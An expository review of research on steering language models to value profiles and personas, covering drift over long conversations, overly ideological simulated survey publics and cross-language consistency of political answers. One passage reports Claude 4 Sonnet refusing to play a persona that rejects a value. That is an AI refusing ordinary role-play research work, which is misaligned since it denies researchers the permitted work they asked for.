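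An assistant steered to prioritize tradition should bring tradition into a question about marriage customs, but probably not into one about buying a laptop. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) tested whether the effect of steering depends on how relevant a question is to the steered value. They steered ten models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Grok-4, toward and away from 32 values, using 500 prompts from five collections of moral and opinion questions. The values include 12 from Schwartz's theory and others from theories of moral foundations, duties and rights.

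The main prompt described the model as a person who "strongly values", "slightly values", "slightly rejects" or "strongly rejects" something, such as the welfare of people close to them. A second kind of prompt contained three sample texts from an imaginary user and an instruction to infer that user's values.

A judge model ranked each answer against five texts whose support for the value was already known, and repeated this with three sets of texts. A statistical model then turned the rankings into a score from −10 (strong opposition) to +10 (strong support). Ranking was more dependable than asking models for a score directly. Models disagreed on whether a text supported or opposed a value for 48% of texts under direct scoring and 29% under ranking.

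Kim and colleagues measured relevance by placing the questions and the values in a shared mathematical space, where texts about similar values lie close together. They then compared the questions nearest to each value with those farthest from it. The models' default answers already leaned one way on the relevant questions but were close to neutral on the irrelevant ones. Steering changed the scores by about the same amount in both groups. The researchers attribute this to models often generating reasons that fit the value, even when the question offers little basis for them.

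This could be real generalisation. All 500 prompts came from collections about values, opinions and moral choices, so the "irrelevant" questions were only the least relevant of these. For example, a traditional person deciding whether to take a better-paid job in a distant city may well think of the family they would leave behind, even though the question isn't about tradition. Under Schwartz's theory, a value should also influence questions that are mainly about neighbouring or opposing values.

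The same result could come from a model that works the value into every answer. The score measures how strongly the whole answer expresses the value, and many of the prompts ask for a choice and reasons. A model could make the choice it would have made anyway, add a sentence about family custom, and score higher on tradition. To separate the two explanations, a tester could score the choice apart from the reasons and add questions on which the value should make no difference, such as sums or spelling, where a large effect would be a fault.

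Two models can apply the same profile to a related topic and reach opposite decisions. In one published example, Kim and colleagues told models to strongly reject the well-being of people close to them, then offered them a chance to give up a personal luxury and donate the money to charity. The profile was about friends and family, while charity mostly helps strangers. Grok-4, GPT-4.1 and several others kept the luxury. Grok-4 reasoned that someone who rejects those closest to them has no reason to help anyone else. This fits the theory, since care for close people and care for everyone are neighbours on the circle. Qwen3 32B donated the money, reasoning that its values required it to act against the interests of those close to it.

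Claude 4 Sonnet refused to play the role. Refusals were most common when the prompt told a model to strongly reject a value, so a weak steering effect can result from refusal even when the model interpreted the profile correctly.

The steering method also mattered. When the researchers steered Qwen3 32B with vectors for Schwartz's values, they shifted some values in its written answers but had only limited control. The gains that Abootorabi and colleagues measured on two-option questions may therefore be weak evidence of how well vectors steer free text, although the two studies used different models and built their vectors differently.

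### From a value profile to opinions

A more practical test of a value profile is whether it helps a model answer survey questions about concrete issues. Kim and colleagues built profiles for 22 demographic groups from 5% of the data in a collection of American opinion surveys. They steered three models with the profiles and checked how often each one picked the group's most common answer. Compared with giving the models only the group's name, the profiles raised average accuracy from 56.6% to 59.1% in Qwen3 32B, from 51.2% to 55.7% in Phi-4 and from 56.8% to 59.1% in GLM-4 32B.

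The benefit was uneven. Phi-4's accuracy for religious groups rose from 44.5% to 57.4%, but GLM-4's accuracy for groups defined by political party fell slightly, from 59.8% to 58.9%. A model can already infer a good deal about voters' opinions from their party, so a general ranking of values may add little. Values thus carry over to specific issues to some extent, but they are far from enough to predict what a group thinks.

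### Profiles that combine unusual views

A model can fill in an incomplete profile by relying on which views usually go together, but this can cause errors when a person's views are unusual. *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (Liu, Diab and Fried, 2024) examines "incongruous" personas, in which one trait makes another less likely according to human survey data, such as a political liberal who supports higher military spending. Models were 9.7% less steerable toward these personas than toward ordinary ones, and they sometimes expressed the group's stereotypical stance instead of the persona's.

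Losing an unusual view is a more serious failure than guessing wrong about an issue the profile doesn't mention, because the view is part of the persona. If someone gives a writing assistant a mixed set of opinions, it may keep the typical ones and drop the rest.

Models fine-tuned on human ratings of their answers were more steerable, especially toward stances associated with liberals and with women, but they expressed a significantly narrower range of views for each persona. A test that only counts how often a model takes the side expected of the persona would miss this loss of variety.

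Kim and colleagues ran a related test on newer models by setting several values at once. When the prompt asked for two similar values in different amounts, the answers roughly followed the requested ratio. Opposed values interfered with each other. The researchers told models to strongly reject both conformity and hedonism and expected both scores to fall equally, but often one fell sharply while the other hardly moved or rose a little.

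In profiles with five values, the one marked "strongly values" dominated the answers, and instructions to reject other values mostly only weakened those values. When a profile combined strongly valued universalism (care for everyone) with strongly rejected benevolence (care for close people), the models moved toward neutral on benevolence but did not really oppose it. Universalism could also lower conformity in profiles meant to raise it slightly.

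These results suggest that a profile such as "tradition first, but independence a close second" is harder to set than either value alone. Spelling out the parts of a value sometimes helps. Telling models directly to reject conformity left its average score at 4.7, which still counts as support, while telling them to reject both obeying rules and avoiding offence lowered it to −1.7. For humility, the direct instruction worked better. It gave a score of 2.5, compared with 4.0 when Kim and colleagues tried to lower humility through conformity and benevolence.

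### After an unrelated conversation

A profile should also stay stable when the subject changes. Kovač and colleagues tested this with 21 models from six families, all from 2024 or earlier. Each model had a short chat on a subject such as chess, with a second copy of the model playing the user, and then answered a values questionnaire in character. The characters were 60 figures from Tolkien's books and, in a separate test, 50 real people.

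Rank-order stability measures how well the characters keep their order on each value. Mixtral 8x7B Instruct was the most stable model, scoring 0.43 with the Tolkien characters and 0.50 with the real people. Qwen 72B scored 0.24 and 0.46. The two GPT-3.5 versions scored 0.15 and 0.20 with the Tolkien characters, and the Llama 2 and Phi models were generally less stable.

The researchers compared the models with people, using two studies that followed participants over time. Rank-order stability was 0.57 between the ages of 10 and 12, and 0.66 between 20 and 28. Kovač and colleagues argue that this comparison favours the models, because years of growing up should change values more than a conversation about chess does, and that scoring below people is therefore a real failure.

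The change of topic may not explain the whole gap, because random answers and a lack of contrast between the characters also lower rank-order stability. Repeating the questionnaire after the same topic would show how much instability remains without a change of topic.

Without a persona, the models looked steadier. In ipsative stability, the steadiness of one respondent's ranking of values, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct scored 0.84 and Qwen 72B scored 0.73, compared with 0.66 and 0.59 in the two studies of people. Comparing these figures directly with the rank-order scores can't show how much a persona reduces stability, because the two measures compare different things. Mixtral's ipsative stability with the Tolkien characters allows a fairer comparison. It was somewhat lower than without a persona but still high.

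The characters' behaviour was often unstable too. In one task, each character chose how many of ten coins to give a beggar who was an elf, dwarf, orc, human or hobbit. In another, the character found someone's bag and could return or steal it. The highest rank-order stability was 0.31 for giving coins and 0.16 for the bag. A task in which characters based on real people planned time for religious practice reached 0.68, perhaps because a well-known person's religion is easier for a model to keep track of than their honesty.

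In the more stable models, as expected, characters who scored higher on benevolence and universalism tended to give more coins, and those who scored higher on power and achievement gave fewer. But the correlation between benevolence and giving was below 0.3 even in Mixtral, so a character's answers to a values questionnaire were a poor guide to what it would do in a specific situation.

### Drift in long conversations

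When Kovač and colleagues extended their first chats from three generated messages to 43, Mixtral's rank-order stability with the Tolkien characters fell from 0.42 to 0.15. Nearly all of the decline happened by message 35. In a separate test with 14 conversation topics, stability was also lower when the opening message was longer.

Mixtral's ipsative stability, by contrast, did not fall as the conversations grew longer. Each character still ranked its values in much the same order from topic to topic, but the differences between characters became less reliable. Kovač and colleagues concluded that the characters were drifting toward a shared value profile, and a further analysis confirmed this.

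The reliability formula given earlier offers a rough idea of the size of the drift. If $V$ is the lasting variance between characters and $N$ the variance from one conversation to the next, a correlation of $r$ between two conversations means that

$$\frac{V}{N} = \frac{r}{1 - r}$$

A fall in the correlation from 0.42 to 0.15 lowers $V/N$ from 0.72 to 0.18. If $N$ stayed the same, the variance between characters fell by about three quarters, and the typical distance between them halved. The correlation would also fall if answers became more random in long conversations, so the differences between characters may have shrunk less than this.

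A user would find this drift hard to notice. After a long chat, the model may still give steady, coherent answers, but they could reflect much the same outlook whichever character it was told to play. Kovač and colleagues suspect fine-tuning is responsible, because it trains models to behave like a helpful assistant.

Kim and colleagues found a similar decline in two newer models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B. They told each model to strongly value or strongly reject benevolence, then asked 100 questions in one conversation without repeating the instruction. They ran the test 50 times for each instruction and shuffled the questions, so differences between earlier and later questions can't explain the decline. Under both instructions, the answers gradually drifted toward neutral, slightly faster when the model had been told to reject benevolence.

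In the older experiment, Mixtral's characters talked about subjects unrelated to their values. In the newer one, Gemma and Qwen answered one question after another about values, so their earlier steered answers could have reinforced the profile. The effect still faded, so a change of subject is less likely to be the only cause. But the newer experiment tested only one value in two open models of moderate size, and it doesn't show how quickly a full profile would fade in a larger commercial model.

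In both experiments, the model received the profile only once, at the start. A developer could repeat it during the conversation, but neither study tested whether this restores the original effect. Kovač and colleagues cite concurrent work on Llama 2 70B that increases the model's attention to its original instruction as it answers. That work aimed to bring a persona's answers after a conversation closer to its answers beforehand.

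## Can a steered model be too consistent across topics?

A value profile can fade during a conversation or fail to carry over to a related topic, but it can also shape a model's answers too strongly. Suppose a persona prompt describes a strong Democrat who rarely follows politics. If the model gives the standard Democratic answer on climate, taxes, banking and veterans' health care, its answers will look perfectly consistent. Few real people answer that way, so a simulated public built from such personas would be more ideological than the country it represents.

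### How loosely people's opinions fit together

Cross-issue constraint is how strongly a population's opinions on one issue predict its opinions on another. The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that constraint is weak in the general public. As Bang and colleagues summarise his account, most citizens form opinions issue by issue, and ideological consistency occurs mostly among the politically engaged. They also cite Baldassarri and Gelman (2008), who described Americans sorting into parties without adopting a whole ideology.

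Achen (1975) and Ansolabehere and colleagues (2008) replied that part of the apparent instability of people's opinions is measurement error in the surveys. Someone with a settled view may choose 5 on a seven-point scale one week and 6 the next because neither option fits exactly. Such errors also make opinions on different issues look less connected than they are.

A result in Bang and colleagues' study fits the reply. When people retook a survey after ten days, the reliability of their answers was 0.65 for strong partisans and 0.75 for independents, so the independents were not answering at random. But partisanship is only a rough substitute for interest in politics, which the survey did not measure.

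Opinions on very different issues can be closely related. Ma and Powell (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?*, asked 376 Americans how far they agreed with 64 statements. Wanting the government to prioritise climate change correlated at 0.58 with thinking that more guns are bad for society. Ma and Powell say opinions can go together because an ideology links them, because people pick them up from the same social circle, or because one follows from the meaning of another. In a realistic simulated public, opinions on different topics should therefore be correlated, but not too strongly.

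### Simulated publics that follow the party line

Bang and colleagues compared simulated respondents with real ones in three American surveys. In the first, from a study of newspaper opinion pieces, 622 people answered 14 questions about climate policy, financial regulation, infrastructure, veterans' care and taxes. The second was the 2024 General Social Survey, from which they used 856 people's answers to 12 questions on subjects such as abortion, crime and free speech. In the third, 1,284 people rated federal spending in five areas.

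Each persona prompt gave a real respondent's age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. The table compares the simulated publics with the human samples, and a value of 1 would be a perfect match.

| Model and survey | Correlation between unrelated issues | Share of answer variance explained by party | Spread of answers within parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B, opinion pieces | 1.73 | 3.18 | 0.91 |
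| Qwen3.8 27B, General Social Survey | 2.36 | 2.46 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3.8 27B, federal spending | 1.58 | 2.74 | 0.87 |
| Gemma 4 26B, opinion pieces | 2.80 | 4.30 | 0.56 |
| Gemma 4 26B, General Social Survey | 3.23 | 3.21 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 4 26B, federal spending | 2.04 | 3.70 | 0.62 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, opinion pieces | 4.65 | 7.56 | 0.41 |

Opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated in steered models as among people, and party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variance. Between two human samples, the ratio never exceeded 1.20 on any of the three measures.

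The highest value in both ranges comes from GPT-6.1 Sol, which the researchers ran on only one survey. It answered all of a persona's questions in a single call, so it could fit each answer to the others. The open models answered each question separately. This difference may have made GPT-6.1 Sol look more ideological. Without GPT-6.1 Sol, the ranges end at 3.2 and 4.3, which is still a large error.

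Telling the models to be less stereotypical hardly helped. Bang and colleagues added an instruction that real people often hold mixed views and that the model should answer as this specific individual. The instruction made the personas less partisan, lowering the correlation between unrelated issues by at most about 15%, but the spread of answers within each party shrank further in every model and survey.

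### How noise hides the problem

Other common remedies are to raise the temperature or to give each persona a life story. Both can lower the correlations to the human level without making the simulated opinions more realistic, because random answers weaken every correlation.

Suppose that two issues correlate at 0.60 across a simulated public when each person's opinion is their average answer over many askings. If each question has a reliability of only 0.4, single answers will correlate at

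$$0.60 \times \sqrt{0.4 \times 0.4} = 0.24$$

Suppose also that real people's opinions on the two issues correlate at 0.30 and that their answers have a reliability of 0.8. Their single answers will then correlate at 0.24, the same as in the simulated public, so one round of answers would not reveal a difference. Averaging five answers per person would, because the correlation would rise to 0.46 in the simulated public but only to 0.29 among the real people.

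Something similar happened with Qwen. On the opinion-piece survey, test-retest reliability was 52% of the human level for the plain demographic personas and 33% to 59% with the remedies. So some of the randomness was already present, but most of the remedies added to it. Bang and colleagues then made the same personas answer more consistently by sharpening, which raises the probability of each persona's most likely answers. The next table gives the results as multiples of the human level, after each party's overall answers were adjusted to match real ones.

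| Persona in Qwen3.8 27B | Reliability before | Correlation between issues before | Reliability after | Correlation between issues after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic profile | 0.52 | 1.21 | 0.94 | 1.66 |
| With diversity instruction | 0.44 | 1.06 | 0.93 | 1.59 |
| With first-person backstory | 0.33 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 1.86 |
| With generated life story | 0.43 | 1.02 | 0.99 | 1.65 |

Before sharpening, the personas with a first-person backstory seemed to have less cross-issue constraint than people, but once they gave steady answers, they had the most constraint of any type in the table.

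Low reliability also creates false changes of opinion. In a simulated survey repeated after ten days, personas given the usual remedies would switch sides on an issue about twice as often as the human respondents did.

Noise is a smaller problem in the other two models. Gemma's demographic personas were about as reliable as people on the same survey, and GPT-6.1 Sol's were 1.38 times as reliable, so their excess correlation was visible without correcting for noise. Higher reliability raises correlations in proportion, which could explain a factor of 1.38 in GPT-6.1 Sol's result, but its personas' opinions would still be about 3.4 times as correlated as people's.

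### Giving each persona its own deviations

Bang and colleagues conclude that simulated people need to differ from each other in lasting ways. Their method, Latent-Predisposition Personas, adds randomly drawn, fixed traits to each persona's demographic profile. None of the traits come from the real respondent's answers.

The first trait is political engagement. A quarter of the personas follow politics very closely, 35% follow it somewhat and 40% rarely do. The prompt for a low-engagement persona describes someone who forms opinions issue by issue, from experience and gut feeling.

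The persona then rates six Schwartz values (tradition, self-direction, security, benevolence, achievement and universalism) as "not very", "somewhat" or "very" important. The idea is that values cut across party lines, so they can link a person's opinions in ways that party does not. The ratings are drawn independently, so a persona can rate both tradition and self-direction as very important, although Schwartz's theory treats them as opposed.

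The third addition is a deviation from the party line on each issue. For every issue, the method draws a number $z$ from a standard normal distribution and turns it into a sentence using two thresholds:

$$|z| < 0.4k: \text{about the same as the party}, \qquad |z| > 1.2k: \text{noticeably different}$$

Values in between become "somewhat" more liberal or conservative. The method applies Converse's account by making the scale $k$ depend on engagement. Highly engaged personas have no deviations. Moderately engaged personas have $k = 1.6$, so they match their party on 48% of issues and differ noticeably on about 5%. Low-engagement personas have $k = 0.6$, so they match their party on only 19% and differ noticeably on about 47%. One example is a strong Democrat who rarely follows politics and is noticeably more liberal than similar people on banking but noticeably more conservative on taxes.

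The model then answers each question in character, and two further steps adjust the answer probabilities. Sharpening raises each probability to a power and rescales the results to add up to 1:

$$\tilde{p}(k) \propto p(k)^{1/\tau}, \qquad \tau = 0.15$$

where $k$ now stands for an answer option. A persona that agrees with probability 0.60 before this step agrees with probability 0.94 afterwards. The chance that it gives the same answer twice rises from 52% to 88%.

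Finally, calibration shifts the answers so that their totals match published survey results, either for the whole population or for each party. The deviations matter because they leave calibration less to change. If every simulated Democrat is certain to agree with a statement but only 60% of real Democrats do, calibration can match the total only by making each persona agree with probability 0.6. Each persona would then answer almost at random. If the deviations have already led 35% of the simulated Democrats to disagree, calibration needs to change only one in 13 of the remaining "agree" answers, and most personas still answer consistently.

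### Results at equal reliability

Noise can make correlations look realistic, so Bang and colleagues compared the methods at the same reliability, 90% of the human level. They measured correlation error, which is how far the correlations between all the questions were from those in the human data. Two human samples differ somewhat by chance, so even a perfect simulation would have some error.

| Survey | Model | Two human samples | New method | Best alternative |
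|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion pieces | Qwen3.8 27B | 1.10 | 1.65 | 2.15 |
| Opinion pieces | Gemma 4 26B | 1.10 | 1.70 | 2.16 |
| General Social Survey | Qwen3.8 27B | 0.72 | 1.11 | 1.36 |
| General Social Survey | Gemma 4 26B | 0.72 | 0.95 | 1.39 |
| Federal spending | Qwen3.8 27B | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Federal spending | Gemma 4 26B | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

The new method had the lowest error in all six cases. It cut the best alternative's excess error over the human samples by between about a fifth and two thirds. The advantage is clear in the first two surveys, but the uncertainty intervals for federal spending include zero. If the comparison had ignored reliability, the life stories would have looked better on the opinion-piece survey with Qwen, where their error was 1.46 but their reliability was less than half the human level.

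The method was also fairly stable when the questions were reworded. Bang and colleagues wrote a second version of the 14 questions in the opinion-piece survey, with the same meaning and answer scale, and correlated the answers to the two versions. At their chosen settings, the new personas kept 83% of human reliability in Qwen, compared with 32% to 44% for the alternatives. In Gemma they kept 101%, compared with 37% to 89%. These figures were lower than the 95% and 124% the new personas had scored with identical wording. The human figure comes from people who saw the same wording twice. People would probably also be less consistent across two wordings, so the percentages somewhat understate how reliable the models are relative to people.

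The researchers also removed parts of the method one at a time. Leaving out the deviations raised the correlation error from 1.68 to 1.85 in Qwen and from 1.84 to 2.36 in Gemma, and replacing all the traits with hobbies and routines raised it even more. Removing the value priorities had a smaller effect, raising the error to 1.78 in Qwen but lowering it to 1.74 in Gemma. Most of the improvement therefore came from telling the model where each person departs from the party, and adding a list of general values did not reliably reduce the error further.

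### What the remedy leaves unsolved

The models did not extend the deviations to issues that the prompt left out. When Bang and colleagues described a persona's views on only three of the five issues, Qwen's answers on the two omitted issues, veterans' care and taxes, still correlated with its answers on other issues 1.53 times as strongly as people's did. The ratio was almost the same with no deviations in the prompt. This failure to generalise resembles those in the previous section and limits the method to surveys whose topics the researcher knows in advance.

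GPT-6.1 Sol, by contrast, was too consistent. It applied each deviation to every question about an issue, so its answers within an issue were about twice as correlated as people's. The new method still did best when the researchers calibrated the model to the whole population's answers, with an error of 2.47 against 3.91. When they calibrated it separately for each party, the new method's error was 2.22, worse than the 1.91 of an alternative method. The researchers could not use sharpening with this model because its interface doesn't provide answer probabilities.

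Simulated people also reacted too strongly to messages. In the federal spending study, some human respondents first read a news-style text about a subject such as crime or health care, which moved their answers on that subject by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. The same texts moved the answers of Qwen's demographic personas by 0.64 standard deviations and those of the new personas by 0.39 to 0.48. All the results come from English-language surveys in a country with two main parties, so it is unclear whether "deviation from the party line" would work where many parties compete.

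### Predicting which opinions go together

A model whose answers are over-correlated can still link the right opinions. Ma and Powell gave GPT-4o a person's possible answer to one statement and asked it to predict that person's answer to another. They repeated this for every pair of the 64 statements and each of the five answer options, then calculated a correlation for each pair. Across pairs, the model's correlations matched the human ones well (*r* = 0.77). The match was nearly as close (*r* = 0.72) for pairs with little similarity in meaning, so GPT-4o was not just matching related words.

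GPT-4o's correlations clustered near −1 and 1, while the human ones lay between −0.65 and 0.76 and were mostly moderate. Part of this difference comes from the method, because each of GPT-4o's correlations is based on five nearly noise-free predictions. If the known answer goes from 1 to 5 and the predictions are 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4, the correlation is 0.87 even though the prediction barely changes. The study is therefore better evidence that GPT-4o can predict which opinions go together than that it exaggerates the links between them.

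Bang and colleagues' results add evidence about the strength of the correlations, and the two studies are compatible. A model that doubled every human correlation would match the human pattern perfectly, but its simulated public would be far too ideological.

A model can become more ideological by predicting individuals more accurately. Suppose 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans agree with each of two proposals, and the two answers are unrelated within each party. Across all individuals, the answers then correlate at only 0.04. A model that knows only a person's party is most accurate, at 60%, when it always gives the party's majority answer. But then all simulated Democrats agree with both proposals, all simulated Republicans disagree with both, and the correlation is 1. A model that instead agreed 60% of the time for Democrats and 40% of the time for Republicans would reproduce the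 correlation of 0.04, but be right only 52% of the time.

Fine-tuning experiments show a similar trade-off. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on answers to the World Values Survey raised accuracy by 8 to 15 percentage points but reduced the spread of the answers. The most accurate model was right 58% of the time and kept only half the spread of human answers. Repeated sampling may not restore that spread. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that a model gave the same answer in over 94% of calls, across seven targets that required varied answers. A model can therefore describe the range of opinion in a population but fail to reproduce it when answering as one member at a time.

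### Philosophers and national groups

On Converse's account, we would expect philosophers to show more constraint than the general public, because they think about their subject for a living. Shi and Haupt (2026), in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, found that models exaggerate constraint even when simulating philosophers. They gave seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the professional profiles of 277 philosophers and asked up to 100 questions from a survey of the field. The real philosophers' answers to a question varied 1.4 to 2.4 times as much as the simulated ones.

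The models exaggerated the link between philosophers' specialisms and their opinions, much as the political simulations did with party. In a survey of 1,785 philosophers, specialists in ancient philosophy were 26 percentage points more likely than others to favour an Aristotelian account of practical reason. In the models, the average gap was 69 points. The strongest link between any professional attribute and any opinion was 0.93 in GPT-5.1, against 0.57 among the 277 real philosophers.

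Unlike Ma and Powell, Shi and Haupt found that the models were also poor at reproducing which opinions go together. The match with the human pattern was at most 0.16. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the real philosophers had answered only 19% of the questions. If they had chosen questions independently, only about ten of them would have answered both questions in a typical pair, and a correlation based on ten people is mostly chance. The models also had less information, since they were given a professional profile but none of the person's opinions.

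Shi and Haupt then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on pairs of answers, training it to prefer a philosopher's real position over its reverse. The overall distribution of its correlations came much closer to the human one, but its answers became less varied. The simulated philosophers disagreed too little, and on 15 questions they all gave the same answer.

Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, tested whether steered models reproduce the correlations between a group's answers to different questions. They had Phi-3 Mini, a small model, answer 193 World Values Survey questions as ten groups, such as Germans, women and conservatives. They compared persona prompts with fine-tuning on Reddit posts by members of each group. Fine-tuning came closer to the groups' real answers on single questions, but persona prompts came slightly closer on the correlations. Both matched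 the correlations poorly (0.09 for fine-tuning and 0.16 for persona prompts), while two random halves of the human data matched each other almost perfectly.

These correlations are between the averages of the ten groups, not between individuals' answers. In the two-party example, the party averages are perfectly correlated even though individuals' answers are nearly unrelated. Williams and colleagues' results therefore show that the model gets the differences between groups wrong, but not whether its simulated individuals are too ideological.

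### When strong constraint is a fault

Some researchers see the models' coherence as a strength. *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) compared more than 500 physicists and philosophers of science with simulated counterparts. The two groups gave similar answers on average, but the simulated group was more coherent, and the paper suggests that machines might be better philosophers.

In a survey simulation, extra coherence is an error because the aim is to reproduce people as they are. In an assistant steered to a value profile, whether extra coherence is an error depends on where it comes from. If an assistant steered to prioritize tradition objects to abandoning a religious custom and also to abandoning a family custom, it is applying one value to two cases. If it also opposes gun control, it may only be copying a combination of opinions that is common among American conservatives but not part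 of the profile. A test of topic consistency that rewards every conservative answer would count both kinds of coherence as successes.

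## Does steering done in one language hold in others?

A developer may train a model on English texts, or build a steering vector from them, and then offer the steered model to people who write in Turkish or French. The steering holds if it moves the answers in those languages much as it does in English. As with rewording, matching answers alone don't show this, so the steered answers also need to be compared with the default answers in each language.

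### Default political answers in different languages

*Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (Weeber, Ceron and Padó, 2025) used the 239 voting-advice statements from *Beyond prompt brittleness* in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. It screened 15 models with that earlier study's five robustness tests and a sixth that varied the instruction. Each model gave 516,240 answers per language.

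Six models passed at least half of the tests on average: Phi-3.5 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Aya 23 8B, Mixtral 8x7B, Command R 35B and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Models were about as robust in the other four languages as in English.

The six models differed from each other far more than any of them differed between languages. Separate tests for each model found significant language differences only in Command R, Aya 23 and GPT-3.5, and only on environmental protection and the welfare state. A regression found no significant difference in overall left-right stance between English and the other languages, but it found that answers in German, Spanish and Italian favoured environmental protection more than those in English. The regression is weaker evidence because it let the effect of language vary by model and used Mixtral as the reference, so these results would normally describe Mixtral alone.

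Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, found many more differences. They gave seven models the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test in 14 languages, including Persian, Russian, Turkish and several eastern European languages. For each language they used the 11 instruction wordings from Röttger and colleagues' study, which gave 11 scores on a social axis (libertarian to authoritarian) and 11 on an economic axis (left to right). They compared the scores for every pair of languages. The table shows how many of the 91 pairs differed significantly.

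| Model | Social axis | Economic axis |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 31 | 25 |
| Qwen3 8B | 16 | 13 |
| Qwen3 14B | 49 | 31 |
| Qwen3 32B | 43 | 33 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 28 | 36 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 53 | 44 |

English answers were among the most left-wing and libertarian in nearly every model. Turkish and Slovenian answers tended to be closer to the centre or further right, and in Aya Expanse 8B the Turkish answers fell in the authoritarian-right quadrant.

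The number of significant pairs measures how reliably a model's languages differ, and a reliable difference can be small. This weakens Gurgurov and colleagues' reading of the higher counts in larger models as a sign that these models hold more finely differentiated views in different languages. In Aya Expanse 8B, the languages are spread over several quadrants, while in the 32B version nearly all of them cluster tightly on the libertarian left. The larger model still has more significant pairs, probably because its scores vary less between wordings, so a smaller gap is significant.

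### Why the two studies disagree

The choice of languages explains part of the disagreement. The other study includes all five of Weeber and colleagues' languages. On the social axis, 16 of the 70 comparisons among these five were significant across the seven models (23%), compared with 223 of the 567 that involved at least one other language (39%).

Differences between models can't fully explain the disagreement, because both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B. In that model, Gurgurov and colleagues found significant social differences in four of the ten pairs among the five shared languages: French differed from German, Italian and English, and English from Spanish. Weeber and colleagues found none in the same model on any policy issue.

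Unusable answers may account for some of this. Weeber and colleagues kept only models that answered reliably, and in every language at least 95% of those models' answers were valid. In the other study, Llama 3.1 8B gave no usable answer to an average of 27.0 of the 62 propositions in Spanish, 15.5 in French and 0.5 in English. (The paper's text gives such figures as percentages, but its table calls them counts, and the smallest values only make sense as counts.) This model's Spanish and English scores are therefore based on partly different sets of propositions.

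The questionnaires also differ. Voting-advice statements concern concrete policies, while the Political Compass Test includes general propositions about authority, religion and sex. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the test's scoring in *Navigating the digital spectrum* and found that only 18 propositions affect the economic score. Switching from one extreme answer to the other on one of these shifts the score by an average of 1.11 points on a scale from −10 to 10. If a translation changes a model's answers to two or three of them, its economic score can move noticeably.

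The unit of analysis probably matters most for Llama 3.1 8B. Suppose a change of language moves a model's average stance by 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1. Weeber and colleagues' tests for each issue compare answers to individual statements, which vary a lot because a model accepts some and rejects others. With 25 statements and a standard deviation of 0.6, the standard error of the difference between two languages is

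$$0.6 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{25}} \approx 0.17$$

and the shift of 0.1 disappears in the noise. Gurgurov and colleagues compare 11 total scores, each of which already combines all the propositions. If those totals have a standard deviation of only 0.05, the standard error is

$$0.05 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{11}} \approx 0.02$$

and the same shift is about five times as large as the error. Both studies used tests based on ranks, but the same reasoning applies to them. One study can thus report almost no language differences and the other a great many, although the model behaves the same way in both.

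Other results also point to small, steady shifts. Debevc and colleagues tested eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models in 14 languages, with 300 combinations of instruction, answer format and other details. Language had a significant effect, which they interpret as a drift in scores rather than a separate way of reasoning for each culture. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) similarly reports that models ranked moral concerns in much the same order whatever the language (a mean correlation of 0.88), but judged more leniently in Chinese.

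But averages can hide opposite changes on individual questions, which a user would notice. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) asked 66 models Swiss political questions and found that consistency across languages ranged from 50% for a Mistral model to 98% for GPT-5.4. The language of a question strongly affects the answers of the weakest models, whatever their average position.

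### Training on English manifestos

A model's default answers may be similar across languages because they all draw on one set of opinions, or because the model has a separate set for each language and these happen to agree. To distinguish these explanations, Weeber and colleagues trained models on English political texts alone and then asked about politics in all five languages. The training should change the answers in all five languages if the opinions are shared, but only the English answers if they are separate.

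They used direct preference optimisation, a form of fine-tuning that gives the model pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred ($y^+$) and one rejected ($y^-$). Training reduces the quantity

$$-\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_0(y^+)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_0(y^-)}\right]\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, $\pi_0$ is the original model's probability, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is a constant that controls how far the model may move from the original. The quantity falls when training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to that of the rejected one.

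The statements came from election manifestos written in English by parties in seven countries, including the United States, South Africa and Ireland. The researchers drew 5,000 left-wing and 5,000 right-wing statements and used each with both orders of the answer options, which gave 20,000 examples. For a statement in favour of regulating markets, the preferred answer was agreement in the left-wing training set and disagreement in the right-wing set. Agreement and disagreement were preferred equally often in each set, so a model couldn't succeed by agreeing with everything.

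Weeber and colleagues trained Phi-3.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B toward left-wing and right-wing views. On most issues, the answers moved as intended in all five languages. Right-wing training had the larger effect because the models already leaned left. After training, Phi-3.5 showed no significant differences between languages. In Llama 3.1 8B, the languages diverged only after right-wing training and only on two issues. The difference was significant for an expanded welfare state but not for restrictive financial policy.

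This is good evidence that the two models don't keep wholly separate opinions for each language, but weaker evidence that the shift was the same size in every language. The significance tests for each issue would miss small differences, for the reason given above, and "restrictive financial policy" applies to only 29 of the 239 statements.

Weeber and colleagues also asked the models to write short opinion pieces on four issues. The left-trained models wrote the most left-wing texts and the right-trained models the least left-wing ones, so the training affected more than the choice between agreeing and disagreeing. But almost all the texts leaned left, even those from right-trained models. The researchers combined the results for each model and didn't compare languages, so the study doesn't show whether opinions in free text shift equally in all five languages.

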